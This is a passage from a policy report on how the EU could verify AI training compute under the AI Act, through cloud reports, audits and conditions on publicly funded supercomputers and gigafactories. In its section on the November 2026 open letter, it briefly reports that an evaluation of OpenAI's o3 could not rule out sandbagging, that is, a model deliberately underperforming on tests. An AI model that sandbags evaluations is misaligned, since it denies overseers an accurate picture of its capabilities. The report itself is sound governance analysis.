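Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so the AI Office needs to hear about a dangerous model while its developer is still training it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Compute governance takes advantage of this by using access to computing power, or information about it, to steer AI development. Few of the world's AI chips are in Europe, so the EU has little control over access, and information is the more realistic tool.

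### Why computing power is easier to control

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but those are much harder to monitor. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe four properties that make computing power different:

- Outsiders can detect it, because a big training run needs a data centre that draws a lot of electricity.
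- Owners can deny people the use of a chip, whereas a file that has spread is out of anyone's control.
- Chips are easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure.
- Few companies supply them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips used in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

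The paper's 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, disagreed about which uses of these properties would be desirable. They also accepted that some specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute, which is the problem with biology models such as ESM3.

The four properties help the EU less than they help the United States. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that Europe has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, against roughly 75% for the US. Inspectors who counted every chip in the EU could still miss most frontier training.

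The Dutch government can influence who makes advanced chips through export licences for the chipmaking machines built by ASML, a Dutch company. But it cannot influence what the chips' eventual buyers train on them, and withholding machines from chipmakers would be a very blunt way to enforce Article 55.

Cloud companies are a more practical target. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and they rent much of that capacity to other companies. All three have data centres and customers in Europe, so EU law can require them to report on what happens there.

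### What developers must report today

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers usually know before the model meets the threshold because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing power in advance.

Suppose a company reserves 10,000 chips for 40 days from 1 March 2027. With the same assumptions about chips as before, the run will cross the threshold around 30 March and reach about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the end. But the company must estimate its compute before the run starts, so its notification is due by 15 March.

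The notification includes the estimated compute and the method for calculating it, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The technical documentation must also state the compute and the training time. The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information.

All these figures come from the developer. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and told nobody, the Commission would have to find out some other way. An employee might report it through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, or a group like Epoch AI might publish an estimate. The scientific panel could also alert the Commission under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*. The Commission could then designate the model even if the company hadn't notified it, under the procedure in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

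But the Commission would again have to ask the company how much compute it had used. The Commission can demand information about models from their providers, but not from the cloud companies that rented chips to those providers.

No developer appears to have been caught understating its compute, but there is an incentive to do so. A small developer that hid a model for a year would save about €2 million, on the earlier estimate of what the Article 55 duties cost, and would risk a fine of up to €15 million. On those numbers alone, hiding the model pays if the Commission's chance of finding it is below about 13%. (A real company would also worry about its reputation and its EU sales.)

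### What energy and export rules already collect

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment report to a European database every year. They give each site's location, owner, installed power, electricity and water consumption, and data traffic in and out, among other things. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

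The 500-kilowatt limit is low enough for AI oversight. If each AI chip and its share of the server need 1.4 kilowatts, 500 kilowatts can power about 350 chips, which would take more than two years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But annual energy totals don't show individual training runs. Ten thousand chips need 14 megawatts and can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, using about 10 gigawatt-hours. A site of that size running at full power all year uses about 120 gigawatt-hours, whether it trains one large model, trains hundreds of small ones or answers questions for a chatbot. The operator also doesn't have to name its customers.

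The Dual-Use Regulation, the EU's main export-control law, requires licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Applicants must state what they are exporting, to whom and for what purpose. But the regulation mainly covers goods that leave the EU, so it gives the authorities no record of 10,000 Nvidia chips arriving at a data centre near Paris, or of what anyone trains on them.

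### Four possible additions

| Addition | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reports on very large runs | Which customers used enough chips to train a large model, and when | Developers with their own data centres |
| Customer identification | The company behind an account and its links to other accounts | What the company does with the chips |
| Independent audit of compute records | Whether the declared total fits the logs, invoices and power use | Runs that the developer conceals from the auditor |
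| Registration of large data centres | Where large numbers of AI chips are and who owns them | Who rents them and for what |

None of the four would show what a finished model can do.

#### Cloud reports

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for using cloud companies in this way. It compares them with banks, which keep records, check identities and act against illicit flows of money on the state's behalf. A cloud company already knows how many chip-hours each customer used, because it charges for them, and it has some technical data on how its hardware is running. The researchers think this is enough to estimate a job's compute and probably to tell whether the job was training. The cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

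Even the estimate of compute would be rough. A bill for 7 million chip-hours corresponds to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips reached 30% of their top speed and to 1.3 × 10^25 if they reached 50%, so the AI Office could not tell from the bill alone whether a model is above the threshold. It could still detect larger discrepancies. If a developer declared 3 × 10^24 FLOP but had rented 20 million chip-hours for the run, the AI Office would have good reason to ask what the rest was for.

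The chips might really have been serving users. Sastry and colleagues explain that a cluster answering users' requests has constant internet traffic, while one used for training mostly reads data stored on site. That distinction was probably clearer in early 2024, when both papers appeared. Developers now do more of their training by having models generate answers and learn from the results, which makes the chips' activity look more like serving users.

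#### Customer identification

Reports are of little use if the AI Office can't tell who the customer is. A developer could rent chips through three subsidiaries with unrelated names, and each might stay below the reporting limit. Cloud companies would therefore have to check who owns and controls their largest customers, much as banks do.

The US started to build such a system. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department made the customer checks binding, so the EU has no working American system to copy.

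#### Independent audits

Reports from cloud providers would leave a large gap, because several leading developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, train in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power, but this would again rely on companies to report their own runs. The gap exists in Europe too. Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Even at the modest speed assumed here, that many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 16 days, with no cloud provider to report the run.

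An auditor could compare the declared compute with software logs of each job, electricity meter readings, and invoices for chips and rentals. Faking all of these consistently would be difficult. The EU already uses this method in its emissions trading system, where factories and power stations calculate their own emissions and an accredited verifier checks their reports every year.

The auditor would also have to check what the developer had left out. Compute for unpublished synthetic data counts towards the total but compute for failed experiments does not, so a developer could move a model below the threshold by relabelling part of the work. Job logs would not always show why the chips were busy, so the auditor might have to interview the engineers.

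Of the four additions, this one would be the most useful to the EU, because it could apply to any developer that sells there, wherever that developer trains its models. The Commission can already ask a provider for its logs and invoices, and it can use its guidelines to recommend which records to keep. A general duty to hire an auditor would probably need an amendment to the Act.

#### Registering data centres

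Registration would be the easiest addition, since operators already fill in the energy report. They could also report the number, type and owner of their AI chips. The AI Office would then know which sites could train a model above the threshold in a few months, and could check whether each large developer's declared training runs are feasible on the hardware available to that developer. Using data collected under an energy law for this purpose would probably need a separate legal basis.

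Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. This is conceivable because few factories make these chips. The registry would have to include the US and Taiwan to work, and nobody has yet settled on a way to mark each chip cheaply without damaging it.

### The open letter of November 2026

In their open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about compute use and evaluation results. According to Uuk, they also ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

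The Commission already has strong legal powers to check evaluation results, but it mainly lacks people to use them. It also lacks an independent source of figures on compute, and hiring more evaluators would not provide one.

Outside evaluators without such powers often can't confirm a developer's results. When METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, did a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, it acknowledged that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that it could have missed the model deliberately doing badly (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. If the EU relies on private testers to check evaluations, it should therefore make sure that they get more access than paying customers do.

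Claims about compute are easier to verify because an auditor doesn't have to judge how dangerous a model is, but they are also less informative. A verified figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have kept Kimi K2.5 in the basic tier, even though it came close to GPT-5.

### How this affects the other changes

Exempting more small models would be safer if the AI Office could detect large training runs itself. Under current law, however, raising the threshold would give it less information, because the duty to notify the Commission starts at the same compute threshold as the Article 55 duties. If the Commission raised that threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, developers of models between the two figures would no longer have to notify it. Developers of qualifying open-source models in that range wouldn't have to document their compute for the authorities either.

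Parliament and the Council could keep notification at 10^25 but start the Article 55 duties at 10^26. Notification should cost a small company much less than a testing programme, and the AI Office would keep its list of models worth watching. The Commission probably couldn't make this change by delegated act, because Article 52 ties notification to the same condition as the stricter tier. Cloud reports could replace some of the lost notifications, but only for runs in Europe.

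Verified figures would matter even more with a moving threshold. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest known run, overstating that run's size would raise the threshold and benefit developers just above the correct one. For example, if a company claimed that the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it really used 2 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then wrongly leave the tier.

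Cloud reports would also reveal some large modifications that the current rules miss. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to retrain Llama 3.1 405B would stay below the one-third limit for modified models, so it would not have to file a notification. But a cloud company would have billed it for about 7 million chip-hours, and a report of that use would at least alert the AI Office.

Monitoring computing power would not detect cheap changes to published weights. The Turin company that fine-tuned an open model for €14,000 needed only about 7,000 chip-hours. If cloud companies had to report every customer that used that much, reports on ordinary businesses would swamp the AI Office, and it would still miss people who use their own machines. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance is weak against small-scale use, especially once the weights are available. For open-weight models, its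 value is early warning. If the AI Office learns that a large training run is under way, it can ask about the developer's release plans before the model is finished.

Early warning could also help with models that developers never release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026). In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš argues that such models may still come under the AI Act. If a developer disagrees, it may not notify the Commission, and nobody outside the company may know that the model exists. A cloud provider's report would reveal the run even if the model's legal status were still disputed, but only if the run took place where the EU could require reports.

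### Objections

Developers' strongest objection is confidentiality. A competitor could use a company's chip-hours to estimate that company's budget and guess when its next model would appear. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator that collects such figures becomes an attractive target for spies, and that staff who later join a competitor would take that knowledge with them. The AI Office could reduce these risks by collecting less. It needs only a range, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP", to assign a model to a tier, and the detailed logs could stay with the auditor. A moving threshold would require a more exact figure, but only for the largest run.

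Relying on cloud companies also creates a conflict of interest. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Google sells computing power to developers whose models compete with its own. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) argues that concentrated industries are easier for the state to monitor but can also gain undue influence over it. The EU would therefore need to check some cloud reports against other records. New duties would probably not give Google much more information about competitors that buy its computing power, because it already has their billing data.

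The cost should be tolerable if only very large runs are checked. A rough guess is that two auditors working for 30 days at €1,500 a day each would cost €90,000, or about 0.6% of the €14 million estimated for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A first audit would take longer. Cloud companies would pay mainly for identity checks and for software that adds up each customer's use. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, which would also protect the privacy of researchers and ordinary firms.

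A developer could split a training run between cloud companies. If each company had to report only jobs above a third of the threshold, four jobs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would go unreported, although their total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. Lowering the reporting limit to 10^24 FLOP, or about €1.4 million of chip time, would catch all four if the AI Office could link them to one customer. Splitting a run also slows it, because the chips must keep exchanging results and connections between distant sites are slower than those inside a data centre. This makes splitting awkward for a small developer, but large companies already train across several sites of their own. For them, only an audit of the whole company would give a reliable total.

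The most serious objection is that most frontier training takes place outside the EU. Strict reporting in Europe could drive away some of the remaining runs, which is why Heim and colleagues think many countries need to adopt a scheme like theirs. But the European Commission applies the AI Act's model rules to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they train. The EU could therefore make an audited compute statement a condition of selling there. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this representative already has to keep copies of the provider's documentation, so it could keep the statement too.

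That should work reasonably well for American companies, which have a lot of European revenue to lose and could hire international auditing firms. It would be even better if other governments accepted the same audits. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Verifying compute figures would be a natural task for such a body, but the US government opposes international regulation of AI.

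Audits would be hard to enforce on Chinese developers. An auditor would need access to data centres in China, which the Chinese government might refuse. A developer that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe could also ignore the requirement. The AI Office would then have to estimate the compute from public information, as Epoch does, and download the model to test it.

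## What does publicly funded computing have to do with the rules?

The EU could most easily check the training runs it pays for, because operators of public supercomputers already log how much each user uses them. Few of these runs are large today, but that could change from about 2028, when the EU hopes to have computing centres that can train a model above the 10^25 threshold in days.

### Supercomputers and AI factories

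The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with national governments and distributes time on them. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* allows the EU to contribute up to €4.12 billion and requires participating states to contribute at least as much as the EU does.

By July 2026 the body had deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful for AI is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put its capacity at about 24,000 "H100 equivalents". The EU compares machines using the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second.

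There are also 19 AI factories, which combine AI-optimised supercomputers with technical help for researchers and companies, and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. The factories are a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Small companies can use them for free to develop new products. Beginners can get a little computing time within two working days, while the "Large Scale" mode is for projects that need more than 50,000 chip-hours within a year (EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*).

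Even 50,000 chip-hours is little computing by the standards of the AI Act. It comes to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP at the rate assumed throughout this report, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. That is below the Commission's guide figure for classing a model as general-purpose at all, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 139 times as much. According to the Council's regulation, the most advanced AI factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

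One project may get much further. In February 2026 the EU opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for a year's use of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity. EuroHPC JU (2026) asked for a model with capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. A private company had to lead each bid, and applicants needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). That must have ruled out most European start-ups. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)).

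EUROPA's model could end up in the stricter tier, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 790 H100-equivalent chips would reach that in a year, so 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity is enough if the total exceeds roughly 32,000 H100 equivalents. JUPITER alone provides three quarters of that number. However, the consortium will spend part of its computing time on experiments, which don't count towards the threshold. The result also depends on how many of the model's 400 billion parameters are active. If all of them were, the model would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens, but with 40 billion active it would take 42 trillion.

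If it does cross, the model loses the open-source exemption and Domyn has to meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission would then be supervising a model it had selected and helped pay for. It would also have to decide on any request from Domyn to leave the tier, which is a good reason to involve the independent scientific panel.

### Gigafactories

The next step is the AI gigafactory, a data centre built to train and run very large models. Companies will build and operate these sites, and the EU and national governments will support them by committing to buy computing time for several years. The EU's purchases can be worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public share to about a third.

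| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU's share of all seven sites adds up to €5 billion, so public support could reach €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's share comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the long-term budget that starts in 2028.

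As of early December 2026, no gigafactory exists. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) originally had a single deadline in November. EuroHPC later extended the deadline for the medium sites to February because some member states had not finished the budget procedures for their share. Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating. A site whose contract is signed in spring 2027 could open in autumn 2028 and reach its full number of chips after that.

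Users of the EU's share must be based in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. Access is free for public bodies, for small companies and "scale-ups" working on their own innovations, and for industrial users whose research the EU already funds. It could matter a good deal whether Mistral counts as a scale-up. The operators can sell the rest of the capacity commercially, including to American cloud companies.

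### The Cloud and AI Development Act and European Frontier AI

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act is meant to address a shortage of data centres and Europe's dependence on a few foreign cloud companies, as LexBlog (2026) explains. The Commission plans to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Act would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is protected enough from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

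The Act needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council (European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)) and still appears to be a proposal in December 2026. Shortly before the proposal was published, the target for adoption was the last quarter of 2027. These measures would not change the duties of model developers. But with more data centres in Europe, any reporting rules the EU adopts for private data centres could cover more training runs.

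European Frontier AI is less far along. France and Germany want the initiative to strengthen advanced AI development in Europe with computing power, talent, research and investment. After a joint cabinet meeting on 17 July 2026, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) announced that the next step, "in the very short term", was to structure the organisations that would run it. The Council also expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer. It is unclear whether either had happened by December. The July statement gave no budget or number of chips.

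In the same statement, the two governments called for a meaningful reduction of administrative burdens in EU digital law, especially for small companies. The additional computing power they promised makes that reduction harder to achieve.

### How computing time moves a developer up a tier

At the same useful speed per chip as before, 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in:

10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

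| Chips used | Comparable to | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | A fifth of JUPITER | 58 days | 19 months |
| 24,000 | All of JUPITER | 12 days | 4 months |
| 40,000 | A large gigafactory at opening | 7 days | 72 days |
| 100,000 | A large gigafactory at full size | 3 days | 29 days |

A government that pays for such a machine can therefore put its own developers in the stricter tier. If Germany gives a start-up 5,000 chips for 60 days to train an open model, the start-up goes from having no Article 55 duties to having all of them. Its model also loses its exemption from the documentation duties.

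In practice, no developer will get a whole gigafactory. At €2 per chip-hour, the €400 million of public money for the first phase of a large site buys 200 million chip-hours over five years. EuroHPC wants 40% of its initial computing time there as ready-to-use services, such as access to existing models, which leaves about 120 million chip-hours. That would be enough for 17 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, but hundreds of research groups will also need the time. Large runs also need many chips at once. Under the tender, operators are to provide them in "a single, undivided allocation" for very heavy jobs such as training large models, but only on a best-efforts basis.

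Raising the threshold to 10^26 would delay the problem. Because a run of that size costs about €140 million at the same price, few publicly funded developers would reach the threshold soon. But if the gigafactories work as planned, some will, and governments would then have a reason to ask for another increase.

Paying for compliance would be simpler. Free computing time for a run of 10^25 FLOP is worth about €14 million to a developer, whereas the Article 55 duties cost perhaps €2 million a year on the earlier estimate. A government that can afford the computing time can probably afford to pay for compliance as well. Gigafactories could also provide some of the compliance work directly, because their ready-to-use services are supposed to include safety filters and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act.

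### Conditions on computing time

A funder that gives away €14 million worth of computing can ask for something in return, and the EU already asks for open release. The Council's regulation allows free access for projects that develop "open-frontier" models and are chosen in an EU-wide competition. It requires that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe can use the results. The Grand Challenge has similar terms.

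Other conditions concern security and foreign influence. Gigafactory operators must screen their users, even for capacity that an American cloud company rents and resells. A public body made up of the Commission and the governments that fund a site will monitor who uses it, and access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns will need its approval. Each operator must also submit a yearly audit report on how users spent the EU's computing time.

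The minimum requirements for gigafactories cover sovereignty, energy and computing performance, but not safety testing. The projects must comply with the AI Act, but this adds no new duties for developers. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) launched a call to improve coordination between AI factories. The call mentions trustworthiness and compliance, but it funds cooperation and support and doesn't make access depend on a test.

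EuroHPC's Governing Board could add such a condition without new legislation, because the regulation lets it set the terms of the EU's computing time. For example, it could require four things from any project that gets more than 2 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP:

- the operator reports the run's total compute to the AI Office;
- the developer keeps full technical documentation, even if the open-source exemption applies;
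- a public institute tests the model for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the weights;
- if the tests find a serious problem, the developer delays the release.

France's INESIA and its German counterpart could do the testing, though they would need more staff. Their governments agreed in July to have them share expertise.

These conditions would cover models that the threshold misses. A European counterpart to Kimi K2.5, trained on a public machine, would get a safety test before release even though Article 55 would not require one. The compute figure would come from the operator's records, so the AI Office would not have to rely on the developer's word. National governments could set similar terms for the computing time they buy. Because developers can decline the offer, these terms should be easier to defend in court than a national law that adds duties for everyone.

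The last condition is the most important, because open release and safety can conflict. If a grant requires a developer to publish its model, and testing then shows that the model can break into hospital networks, the developer has committed to a release it shouldn't make. The Board should write an exception for such cases into the grant before training starts.

Conditions on public computing time bind only the developers who want it, so they would not reach Google or DeepSeek, or Mistral when it trains in its own data centre. If the conditions are too demanding, a developer with €14 million to spend will rent chips elsewhere. They are also hard to enforce after training, when the developer has the finished model. The Board could keep some leverage by making next year's computing time depend on how the developer behaved this year. Small companies with no other way to train a large model are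 the most likely to accept the conditions, but they also have the least money for tests.

### Should Europe pay for this at all?

Supporters of "public AI" want governments to fund open models on shared infrastructure, so that hospitals, schools and companies can use AI that no single company controls. Felix Sieker, Alek Tarkowski and colleagues argued for this in a 2025 white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Tarkowski's organisation, Open Future, campaigns for digital commons. Universities, start-ups and some members of the European AI Forum would benefit from the free computing. The Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, backed the gigafactories in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026).

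The Swiss model Apertus is their best example so far. Public institutions trained it on a public supercomputer and published its weights, data and methods. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It is more open than anything from Mistral or DeepSeek, but it was well behind the best models when it came out in September 2025.

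A second dispute is about who may supply the computing power. In March 2026, 25 heads of European cloud companies asked for reserved shares of public contracts, which their companies would win, and for rules to exclude providers subject to foreign law. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) argues that strict rules of this kind would mostly hurt European users. Barczentewicz wrote it for the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre whose funders include companies with interests on both sides of the issues it covers.

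His argument is strongest on supply. Only three EU-based companies appeared in the top three tiers of an independent ranking of AI cloud providers, and one of those, Nebius, came out of the Russian company Yandex. He expects shortages of advanced chips and memory to last at least through 2027, and large AI companies have already booked much of the best capacity. A European developer barred from American providers would have to train more slowly or on a smaller scale. He accepts that the burden is modest for companies that only adapt or run open models. He also doubts that European ownership offers full legal protection, since the French cloud company OVH received a Canadian production order for data it held in the EU.

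After his paper appeared, the US banned exports of Anthropic's most capable models, which showed that Europe can lose access to American AI even if it excludes no one. That weakens his advice to rely on a secure place among Washington's partners. But the ban also supports his point about supply, because the gigafactories will depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), and in preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC told operators to comply with US restrictions on how they use American chips. The Commission's June proposal, with its criteria for public buyers, looks closer to the limited approach he preferred than to the ban he feared.

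Writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel in 2024, Bertin Martens asked whether Europe should try to catch up at the frontier or do well just below it. He doubted that public supercomputers would help much, because Europe lacked companies that could earn back the rising cost of frontier models, and he saw more promise in applying AI across the economy. Bruegel gets money from European governments and from companies, including large American technology firms that sell the models Europe would otherwise build, so his argument should be judged on the figures. They support it more strongly now than when he wrote. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost about €700 million at €2 per chip-hour, which is more than all the public money for the first phase of a large gigafactory.

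The EU has nevertheless decided to try, and near-frontier models have become cheaper than Martens could have known. On the same assumptions, the computing for a final training run of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, like Kimi K2.5's, costs about €8 million, not counting data, salaries and failed experiments. European developers could train several models of that size a year on publicly funded computers. These models would fall just below or just above 10^25 FLOP, where compute is the least reliable guide to how dangerous a model is.
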